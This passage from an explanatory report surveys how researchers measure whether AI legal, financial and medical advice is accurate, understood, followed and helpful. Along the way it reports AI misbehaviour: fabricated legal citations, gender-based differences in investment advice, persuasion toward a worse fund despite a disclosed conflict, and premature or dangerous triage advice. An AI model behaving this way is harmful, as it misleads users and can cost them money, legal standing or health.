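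The study also shows that a win rate can be weak evidence. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the others, counting only cases with a clear judgment for one side. Of the 406 flagged cases that had ended, only 47 had such a judgment. Plaintiffs won three of those, so one or two more wins would have reversed the comparison.

Even the difference in dismissals doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. AI may have produced worse complaints, or it may have made it easier for people with weak claims to sue. A plaintiff with a weak claim might have done just as badly with a complaint she wrote herself, or might never have sued without AI. The study can't separate these explanations, and many recent cases were still open.

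The success rate is the wrong measure for people who would not otherwise have sued. Filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. As Cohen-Sasson notes, more people may win if more people sue and the success rate holds steady. If 1% succeeded in both periods, successful plaintiffs would rise from about 42 to 64 a quarter, and unsuccessful ones would increase by about 2,250. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the winners gain and how much everyone else loses from the failed lawsuits.

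AI use is probably even more common in some state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. This doesn't show whether the plaintiffs were right to sue.

### Counting fabricated citations

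The best-known evidence of AI's failures in law is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It covers court decisions about *hallucinated* material, meaning cases, quotations or arguments that an AI system made up or misrepresented. It listed 1,522 decisions by the end of May 2026, and 2,334 by late November according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

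Charlotin's database mostly includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses fabrications that nobody noticed. There is also no count of all the filings that used AI, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right, given how many people now draft lawsuits with AI.

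The number of cases also seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI models. But he appears to add many decisions late, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise, which would erase some of the fall. The database grew by 812 decisions between the end of May and late November, but only 493 of its decisions date from July onwards, and June alone is unlikely to account for the rest. Fewer invented cases would also not mean fewer of the subtler mistakes in Harvey's test, which courts have less reason to mention.

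The database also records what the court did about the material. Many people received only a warning, though one self-represented litigant had to pay $1,000, and a court barred another from filing anything more without a lawyer. These penalties harmed the people who relied on AI, but they don't show whether the fabricated material changed the result of the case.

National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* describes a case in which using AI might have harmed a litigant. Antonio Miller, who had no lawyer, sued the Colorado Department of Revenue over tax collection tied to his restaurant. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing his claims, and Miller filed objections citing cases that AI appeared to have invented. In September 2026 the district judge struck out the objections that contained misstatements and refused to let him file corrected ones. If success means getting a fair hearing,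 Miller was clearly worse off, but his chances of winning may have been no lower, since the magistrate judge had already recommended dismissal. Clients who sue their lawyers for malpractice have similar difficulty proving how much a mistake harmed them.

Trials in Los Angeles could provide better evidence. Stanford University reports that its researchers are running a randomised trial of redesigned eviction notices with text-message reminders. They also plan to evaluate an AI tool that checks for legal errors before the court enters a default judgment, and another that directs people to legal help. Because they are working with the court, they should be able to see whether tenants respond and how their cases end. But the notices don't depend on AI, and the error checker is for court staff. Even if both work, that won't show whether a tenant who asks a chatbot what to do is more likely to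 keep her home.

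## Defining success in financial advice

Success is often harder to measure for investment advice than for medical or legal advice, even though bank statements record results to the cent. Returns from one year to the next are mostly luck, the right amount of risk depends on the investor, and pension advice can take 40 years to pay off.

Suppose a chatbot persuades a 35-year-old woman to move her retirement savings from cash into a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies, and the fund loses 20% of its value the next year. The advice was probably good even though she lost money. Advice to put everything into one technology company would have been bad even if its shares had doubled.

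### How long luck takes to even out

A short calculation shows how long a record would have to be before it said much about an adviser's skill. Let α be the true advantage of following the adviser, in percentage points a year, over an alternative such as a simple index fund. Let σ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the random swings in that yearly difference. Over T years good and bad luck partly cancel, and the random error in the average shrinks to σ/√T. The advantage stands out only if it is at least z times that error, and researchers usually set z at about 2. Setting α equal to zσ/√T and solving for T gives:

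T = (zσ/α)²

If the advantage is 1 point a year and the noise is 15 points, T is 30², or 900 years. A comparison between someone who holds shares and someone who holds cash should have roughly that much noise. Comparing two share portfolios of similar risk removes most of the market's swings, and if the noise is then 5 points, T falls to 100 years.

Even these figures are optimistic. After 900 years, the measured advantage would be as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, and an 80% chance of detecting the advantage would take about 1,800 years (or about 200 with the lower noise). The formula also applies only if the adviser's skill stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months. Pooling users' records helps, but not in proportion to the number of users, because a million people who follow the same advice into the same fund gain and lose in the same years.

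An extra percentage point of return a year is still valuable. At 5% a year, $100,000 grows to about $432,000 in 30 years, and at 4% it grows to about $324,000. So advice can make a large difference to someone's retirement even if nobody can detect its effect in her returns.

Users also don't always need the highest return. Suppose one portfolio is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 15% next year, while another is certain to gain 3%. The first gains 7.5% on average, and a man of 30 saving for retirement should probably choose it, since he has decades to recover from a bad year. A woman of 64 who needs her $100,000 next year to pay off her mortgage should choose the second, because the first would leave her $15,000 short half the time. If a chatbot recommends the first to her and it gains 30%, she will have $130,000 and may see no reason to complain, even though the advice didn't suit her.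 The rules for human advisers require investments to suit the client, and she could not tell from her balance whether this one did.

### Advice that pays off within months

The results of much financial advice depend very little on luck. Suppose a man has $5,000 in a savings account that pays 4% and owes $5,000 on a credit card that charges 24%. If he uses the savings to pay off the card, he will be about $1,000 better off after a year, whatever the stock market does. In the formula, σ and T are both close to zero.

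| Advice | What to count | When it shows | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a cheaper fund | Fees paid | Within a year | The cheaper fund may be riskier |
| Correct a tax return | Penalties and interest | Months to years | The tax office may never notice an error |
| Claim a benefit | Payments received | Weeks to months | The user may have been about to claim anyway |
| Repay a debt | Balance and interest | Months | The user may have no cash left for emergencies |
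| Build an emergency fund | Bills missed after a shock | At the next shock | The fund looks idle until then |
| Invest for retirement | Income in old age | Decades | Luck outweighs the advice |

The quick measures are better evidence than investment returns, but they can still mislead. In one test, a chatbot told a user to pay off the debts with the highest interest rates first. According to Rachana Baid in Mint, it did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have much worse consequences in the UK than a credit card balance. Someone who followed that advice could lose their home despite paying less interest.

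### How accurate the answers are

That example comes from a test of AI answers about money that Saturn, a British financial technology firm, commissioned in July 2026. An experienced paraplanner, who prepares the research and reports behind an adviser's recommendations, put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. Baid reports that the 17 current models answered accurately 43% of the time. They failed on 88% of the harder, multi-step questions and gave accurate answers to simple ones only 54% of the time.

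An answer counted as accurate only if it included everything a qualified adviser would think essential, whether a number, a time limit, a rule or a warning. An answer could therefore fail without containing anything false, so it doesn't follow that 57% of the answers would have misled someone. The standard is also harder to meet on complicated questions. A model that includes each required item 90% of the time would pass 81% of questions with two required items but only 35% of questions with ten.

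Saturn also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI software to advice firms. Baxter's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* describes the company's plan to make regulated advice cheap enough for firms to serve smaller clients under the UK's Consumer Duty. Those clients are the people most likely to ask a free chatbot instead, so Saturn gains if they distrust the chatbot's answers.

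This is a good reason to discount the headline figure, but it applies less to the individual errors, which anyone can check against the rules. One answer about pensions would have exposed the user to a tax charge of up to £17,500. The gap between free models (37% accurate) and paid ones (about 51%) is more believable than either number alone, since the same standard applied to both. It suggests that people who can't afford a paid model get worse answers.

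The same answers could score much higher under a more forgiving standard. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked five free AI tools 15 common money questions and gave each answer up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. In principle, an answer with a badly wrong tax figure could lose all 20 points for accuracy and still score 80 out of 100, whereas an otherwise perfect answer that omitted one warning would fail Saturn's test. Neither test measures how much money a user would gain or lose.

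### Judging advice against a model of a good financial life

Retirement advice needs a different test, because the results take too long to arrive and there is no single correct answer to check. Economists can compare the advice with what a sensible person would do according to *life-cycle theory*. The theory assumes that people care about how much they can spend in each year of their lives, and that an extra dollar is worth more to them in years when they have less to spend. They should therefore save while they are earning well and draw on their savings when they lose a job or retire. They should usually hold a lot of shares when young and fewer later, when they have fewer years of wages left to make up for a loss.

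The standard version gives the benefit of spending an amount c in one year as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures how much the person dislikes risk. It multiplies the benefit by β for each year of delay, so a β below 1 means the person prefers to spend sooner. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to c^(−γ). With γ at 5.3, halving someone's spending makes an extra dollar about 39 times as valuable to her, so a good plan avoids sudden drops in spending.

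Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used this theory to test what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice all their lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest, and kept the messages of 952 people. Using ordinary people's own words matters because people leave out details. Only 34% mentioned a dollar amount when describing their finances.

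The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22. Each year, the program gave each simulated person a set of messages from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to fit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model turned the answer into amounts to spend and invest. The program then drew that year's pay rises, job losses and market returns at random from realistic ranges. In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 after tax received advice that amounted to spending $44,378 and saving the rest, mostly in a diversified share fund.

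GPT-5.2's advice was better than what most respondents were doing. A third of them held no stocks, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, nearly everyone came to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. The proportion of their savings in stocks fell after about age 45, as the theory recommends.

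Part of that improvement comes from comparing simulated lives with real ones. The simulated people started at 22 without debt and took the advice every year, while the real people had already lived through whatever had kept them from saving. Choukhmane and colleagues also applied the advice once to each respondent's actual finances, which gives a fairer estimate of what one conversation could do. This raised the proportion who owned shares by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

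The advice was worst after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even for people with plenty of savings. Under the theory, these people would barely have cut their spending, because covering a gap in income is one of the main reasons to have savings.

GPT-5.2 also rarely advised people to rebalance. If someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds and the shares rise by half, shares go from 60% to 69% of the portfolio, which is more risk than the person chose. GPT-5.2 mostly told people where to put new savings and did not suggest moving existing ones. A prompt that gave full details of the person's finances and asked for professional life-cycle planning reduced the drop in spending after a job loss but did not improve rebalancing. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

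### Who ends up with more

The researchers also repeated the simulation using messages from one group of people at a time. Every group had the same job losses, pay rises and market returns, so the differences in wealth came from the advice. In real accounts, luck would easily hide gaps of this size.

| Whose messages led to less wealth | Shortfall at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) | Less in shares |
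| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) | Less in shares |

To see why women received different advice, the researchers took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. GPT-5.2 recommended a share of diversified stocks that was 1.5 percentage points lower in a given year for messages written by women and labelled female than for messages written by men and labelled male. About two thirds of that gap came from what women wrote, and one third from the label alone. The label's effect is harder to defend, because GPT-5.2 gave different advice to people who had said the same things about their finances.

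But less wealth at 60 does not always mean worse advice. Someone who dislikes risk may be right to hold fewer shares and accept a smaller pension. GPT-5.2 also recommended so much saving that the theory can explain it only with a β of 1.034, which means caring more about spending next year than this year. By that standard most people in the simulation saved too much, and where the wealth gap was largest, the group whose messages led to less saving may have had the better advice.

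### What the simulation takes for granted

Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. People follow only part of it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean workers to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The workers then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one cautious, and could revise their choices. Their final choices reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably change their expected return for that risk.

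Partial adherence can change which advice is best, so the gains in the simulation can't simply be scaled down to 37%. Suppose a woman saves 5% of her income, should save 15%, and moves halfway to whatever rate a chatbot suggests. If it suggests 15%, she will save 10%, but if it suggests 25%, she will save 15%. Choukhmane and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-5.2's high saving targets allow for partial adherence. If so, the advice is too demanding for the people in the simulation, who follow it fully, but about right for people who follow it only partly.

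The other assumption is that life-cycle theory describes what people want. Its broad recommendations, such as having some savings and spreading investments widely, hold for most reasonable goals, but the finer ones depend on details. More than 98% of the withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of savings a year, which is too little according to the theory but may be right for someone who wants to leave money to her children. The simulation also leaves out choices about housing, insurance and debt, which matter more than the stock market to many households. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey reports that Choukhmane himself says there are no clear benchmarks for AI financial advice.

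Whether human or AI investment advice looks better can depend on the adviser's fee. In King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), 190 professional advisers and nine AI models chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The researchers estimated that £100,000 would grow in 20 years to £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, and with a fee above 1.03% even the most cautious AI would leave the client with more. The comparison may also depend on what else the client gets for the fee, such as someone to talk her out of selling in a crash.

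### Human advisers and their commissions

Researchers have also tested human advisers without waiting for returns. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors to meet advisers and present different portfolios. Some portfolios were invested in whatever had recently done well, some held a lot of one company's stock, and some were in index funds with very low fees. The advisers often failed to correct clients' mistakes, and reinforced those that suited their own interests. They encouraged chasing returns, and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. That last recommendation looks bad even before the returns are known, because the client is certain to pay higher fees but may not earn higher returns.

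ideas42's *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry* estimates that such conflicts lower investors' returns by about 1% a year. This is the same size as the advantage in the earlier calculation, so a client might need a century or more of returns to notice what the conflict was costing her. An auditor can see it in one meeting.

GPT-5.2 did better here, since its advice moved people toward diversified funds. The comparison is loose, because the auditors' project began in 2008 and nobody has tested GPT-5.2 in the same meetings. GPT-5.2 also had no commission to earn, though a company could change that. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points,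 and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

### The missing evidence from real accounts

No published field experiment appears to have offered a chatbot's financial advice to some people and not others, then compared their real accounts. Two studies come close. Choi and colleagues describe a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which savings bank customers received AI-based advice before a series of investment decisions, but the system was built for that task. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, Moss and colleagues (2026) used data from an AI investment adviser and found that investors acted on its recommendations. Investors who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took. That may mean they should have left the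 system alone, or that less skilled investors intervene more.

In a field experiment, researchers could use bank records to check within a year whether people offered the advice paid less in fees and interest, missed fewer bills and had more emergency savings. For pensions, the researchers could record how much people saved and how widely they spread it without waiting for anyone to retire, but would still need something like life-cycle theory to judge whether those choices were good.

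## Finding out whether the advice was understood and followed

The simulated savers who took GPT-5.2's advice every year could neither misread nor ignore it, but real people do both. Researchers can test most easily whether someone understood the advice in an experiment, where they can ask right away. Whether the person followed it usually becomes clear days or weeks later, outside the conversation with the chatbot.

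### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to deal with medical problems as if they had come up at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-level scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario.

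The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

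The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no user involved. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

| | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
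|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people used very similar words to describe symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

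Chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of users included one in their answer. So even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, about half of the users who had seen a relevant condition left it out. They outnumbered the users whose chatbot never named one.

Many users saw the right answer but had no good way to recognise it, so they may not have been careless. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

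The results for the level of care are less striking but matter more, since a patient can go to the right place without knowing what is wrong. The models alone chose the right level 56.3% of the time, so users who copied them exactly would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. Users actually chose the right level less than 44.2% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the control group. The gap between the models and their users was about 12 percentage points, compared with 60 for identifying the condition. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

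The participants were also paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill. A man with real chest pain can notice that it has spread to his jaw, and he has more reason to read the reply carefully, but he is also frightened, which may make him read it less well. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the comparison with the control group should still be fairly reliable, because people in that group were pretending too.

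### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted how well users did. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. But in several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Exam questions state the relevant findings in medical language and include the right answer among the options, so they test a model's medical knowledge but not whether a layperson can get that knowledge from it.

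Simulated patients seem more promising, because they at least have a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them. That is a little over halfway from what the models scored on their own to what their human users scored, so the simulation reproduced some of the drop.

The simulation failed to predict which scenarios would go wrong. For the level of care, real people scored only about 2 or 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. A developer who used the simulation to decide which conditions needed work could easily have worked on the wrong ones.

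The simulated patients were also too similar. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. This probably happened because one model played every patient from a complete written case. Real participants forgot symptoms, asked about stress, and in one case deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot.

### Do newer models do better?

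Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Those studies offer limited support because the best-known ones, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* and the re-examination by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, put written cases directly to the models without involving users.

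Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with members of the public and 2026 models. The closest thing is a much larger trial in China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and compared AI with an ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but no results seem to be available yet.

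There is some evidence on whether newer models ask for what the user has left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in July 2026 on four cases that open with a vague, misspelt message. In nine of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient first reports only vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

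A short instruction to ask the most important questions first changed this in part. No model then opened with self-care advice, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model, with scripted patients, so the counts illustrate the problem but are not an error rate. The results still suggest that a patient who leaves out the crucial fact can get a fluent answer to the wrong problem.

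Google has tested a somewhat newer model than the one Oxford tested, on people with real appointments ahead of them. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared a plain chatbot with versions that led the patient through steps such as describing the problem and listing questions for the doctor, in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. All the versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the structured versions felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. This is a good reason to think the design of the conversation matters as well as the model.

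However, patients can feel prepared without having understood the advice. Clinicians rated some of the same conversations for safety and completeness, and their ratings had no significant correlation with the patients' own. The test was for a correlation of at least moderate strength, so a weak one may exist.

A more direct check is to ask users what they are going to do next and why. Nurses call this teach-back, and the Oxford researchers' two questions served a similar purpose. A chatbot could ask at the end of a conversation and would need no data beyond the chat. But it would get no answer from users who had already left, including patients who stopped reading at the bland-food advice.

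### What people say they did

Someone who understands advice may still not act on it. The best evidence on this comes from a trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. The eight groups differed in how much the instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether the chatbot could see personal details from the participants' questionnaires. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done.

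Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

The 59.5% makes the 75.6% much harder to interpret. Some of the 59.5% is probably genuine, since a chatbot talking about gardening will suggest things to plant, and planting them is pleasant. But people also like to give researchers a helpful answer, and they may count something they were going to do anyway as following advice. If these habits explained all of the 59.5% and were equally common in the other groups, only about 16 percentage points could be credited to the advice about problems. That estimate is too low, because some people surely did take up the suggestions about their hobbies. Even so, 75.6% can't be the share of people whose behaviour the advice changed.

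Asking users whether they followed the advice, yes or no, also doesn't show how much of it they followed. A person whose chatbot suggested seeing a doctor, drinking less and going to bed earlier might say yes after a week of going to bed earlier, without having done the other two.

Of the three things the researchers varied, only the chatbot's access to personal details clearly affected adherence, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 percentage points. Access to personal details may also matter less than how often people use the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. Adherence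 after a single conversation may therefore be a poor guide to whether regular users follow advice.

Even among participants who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. This would be worrying if the advice were bad, but Luettgau and colleagues used a filter that caught and replaced harmful replies. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The advice groups had no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby group, so their high adherence is not evidence that the advice helped.

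### Do people follow doctors' advice more often?

Patients don't always follow medical advice. DiMatteo (2004), in *Variations in Patients' Adherence to Medical Recommendations*, combined 569 studies and found that patients followed about 75% of what doctors recommended. The figure is lower for long-term treatment, at about 50% in developed countries according to the World Health Organization's *Adherence to Long-Term Therapies* (2003).

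These studies don't show that people follow GPT-4o's advice as readily as their doctor's. Participants in the AI trial chose the area of life they wanted advice on, and could say they had followed the advice if they had acted on it just once in the following weeks. A patient with high blood pressure has to take a tablet every day for years and may feel no different. The studies of doctors also measured adherence in many ways, including pill counts and blood tests, while the AI trial relied on what participants reported.

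What users say they did could be very different from what they did. Rand and colleagues (1992), in *Metered-Dose Inhaler Adherence in a Clinical Trial*, fitted patients' inhalers with a device that recorded each use. About 73% of the patients said they used the inhaler three times a day on average, but the device showed that only about 15% came close. Nobody seems to have checked what users of AI advice say against an independent record on any scale. Reports of going to hospital are probably more accurate than reports of a daily habit, because a hospital visit is easier to remember.

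### Asking users later

A follow-up question is still the cheapest way to find out what people did, and the only way to learn why someone ignored the advice. It works in medicine, law and finance.

The main weakness of follow-up surveys is that most people don't answer them. Luettgau and colleagues recruited paid survey volunteers, who had a reason to come back. Tan and colleagues instead notified users of a health app after 14 days and got answers about only 95 of 866 conversations. In 59 of those 95 cases, the user had seen a clinician in the meantime. Among these users, 33 of the 46 who had used the structured chatbot said they had raised the topics they had prepared, as did 9 of the 13 who had used the plain one. One more yes in the smaller group would have raised its rate by almost 8 points, so the comparison shows very little. Nonresponse is also unlikely to be random, because people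 harmed by the advice may be less able to reply. Someone who lost her home after following a chatbot's advice, for example, is likely to have more urgent things to do than fill in a survey.

The user only has to agree to be contacted, and the privacy risk is usually small. But a notification asking whether someone went to the clinic or saw a divorce lawyer reveals what the conversation was about to anyone who picks up the phone.

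### Medical and pharmacy records

Records don't depend on people's memory or politeness. *Primary Medication Non-Adherence* (Fischer et al., 2010) matched electronic prescriptions with insurance claims and found that patients never collected about 28% of prescriptions for new medicines. But a pharmacy record shows only that someone collected the medicine, not whether the patient took it. It also tends to miss medicines bought without a prescription, the kind a chatbot is most likely to recommend.

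Until recently a chatbot company had no access to records like these. In July 2026 OpenAI began letting adults in the United States link their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health Feature for All US Adults*, the medical records come through b.well, a company that gathers data from about 2.2 million healthcare providers. ChatGPT can then use records of a person's medicines, test results and recent visits. If it tells a man to have his blood pressure checked and a reading appears in his record a week later, he has probably followed the advice.

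If no reading appears in the linked records, the patient may still have had one taken at a clinic that isn't connected, or used the machine at a pharmacy. Suppose 80 of 100 users see a doctor as advised, but the linked records include only 70% of those visits. Adherence will appear to be 56%. Advice to stay at home is harder to check, because the records show no visit whether the patient stayed at home or went somewhere unconnected. Hua and colleagues cite a KFF finding that 41% of people who use AI for health information do so largely to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, so this problem will be common. Records can also be out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

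People who never link their records are missing from the data. They probably include many of the people who rely on chatbots most, such as those who have no regular doctor and so have little to link. An evaluator who looks only at conversations in a separate space for health could also miss most of the relevant ones. Among people who tried an earlier version with such a space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it.

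OpenAI says it will not use linked records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or to target advertisements, whatever the user's other settings. By default, ChatGPT asks permission each time before using the records to personalise a reply, though users can choose to allow it always. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the data synced from it within 30 days. Details already mentioned in a conversation stay there until the user deletes the conversation.

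These are sensible limits, but they make it harder to learn whether the advice worked. The permission covers personalised replies. OpenAI's announcement does not mention using the records to study whether people followed the advice, and a company that wanted to do so ought to ask separately. If OpenAI keeps its promise about training, it can't use the best evidence of what users did next to train its models to advise them better. It also won't see the later records of users who disconnect. If they leave because the advice was bad, the remaining records will make the advice look better than it was.

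Even so, many patients would be right to hesitate to link their medical records, which contain far more than the one visit an evaluator needs. Linking a record also creates another copy that someone could steal or a court could demand. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not apps that patients choose to send their own records to. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health for consumer use* noted in January that OpenAI had not said the service complied with HIPAA. In a less intrusive design, the hospital would check one fact about each patient, such as whether they came in within a week, and send back only totals for large groups. The company could then learn what share of patients followed the advice without holding anyone's record.

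### Court dockets

A court's docket, its official list of what each side has filed, can show whether and when a tenant responded to an eviction claim. It is more reliable than the tenant's memory and covers people who would never answer a survey. Most US dockets are public, so a researcher can often read one without anyone's consent. But linking a docket to a tenant's conversation with an AI requires the tenant's name or case number, and the tenant should have to agree to that.

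Court records leave out disputes that never reached court, so they miss some of the best legal advice. If a chatbot persuades a man to drop a hopeless claim before filing it, the records look the same as if he had never had a dispute. Some court records are also closed to the public. California generally withholds eviction records unless the landlord wins within 60 days, which protects tenants from future landlords but hides many of the cases in which tenants did well. A researcher would need the court's cooperation to see those cases.

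The privacy risk is mainly to people who are still in a dispute. For example, a tenant may have told the chatbot that she can't prove the heating was broken. Her landlord's lawyer would want any file that links that conversation to her case number.

### Bank data

Bank data is probably the best record of whether people followed financial advice, because following much of that advice means moving money. If a chatbot tells a man to pay off his credit card from his savings and he does, the transfer and its exact amount appear within days. Bank data can also show that someone followed the advice only in part, such as by paying off $2,000 of a $5,000 debt, which a yes-or-no survey would miss.

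Data from linked accounts misses cash, accounts the user hasn't linked and people without a bank account. These gaps can make it look as if a user ignored advice they followed, or the reverse. A woman who moves $500 a month into savings at another bank seems to have spent it, and a man who pays off one card by borrowing on an unlinked one seems to have reduced his debt.

The account holder has to consent, but a joint account also exposes the spending of a partner who may not know the data is being shared. A year of transactions also reveals much that is unrelated to debt, including clinic visits, church donations and restaurant bills. For most questions, an evaluator needs only a few numbers, such as the balance owed and the interest paid each month, and could ask for those alone.

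### Actions the system carries out itself

These checks are unnecessary when the chatbot carries out its own advice, such as by booking the appointment, filing the form or making the transfer, because its log records what it did and when. ChatGPT can already take some actions through other services that a user has connected. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data. It says extra safeguards check that the sharing matches the request, and that ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

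A log of this kind doesn't record what the user still has to do in person, such as attending an appointment the chatbot booked or appearing in court after it filed a tenant's response. It also leaves out people who don't want software acting for them, and they may be the same people who would have questioned the advice. The privacy risk is different too, because each action can pass information to someone new, such as the clinic or the running partner.

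Adherence is weaker evidence that the user understood the advice when the system carries out more of it. If a man is advised to pay off his credit card, and he checks his balance and makes the transfer himself, he at least has a chance to notice that he needs the money for rent. If the system sets up the transfer and he only taps a button to confirm, the log will show that he followed the advice whether or not he understood what he was agreeing to.

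## Finding out whether the advice helped

A log showing that a man paid off his credit card the day a chatbot told him to doesn't establish that the advice made him better off, because he might have paid it off at the end of the month anyway. His wealth a year later would be Y₁ if he got the advice and Y₀ if he didn't. The effect of the advice on his wealth is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both numbers, because he either gets the advice or doesn't.

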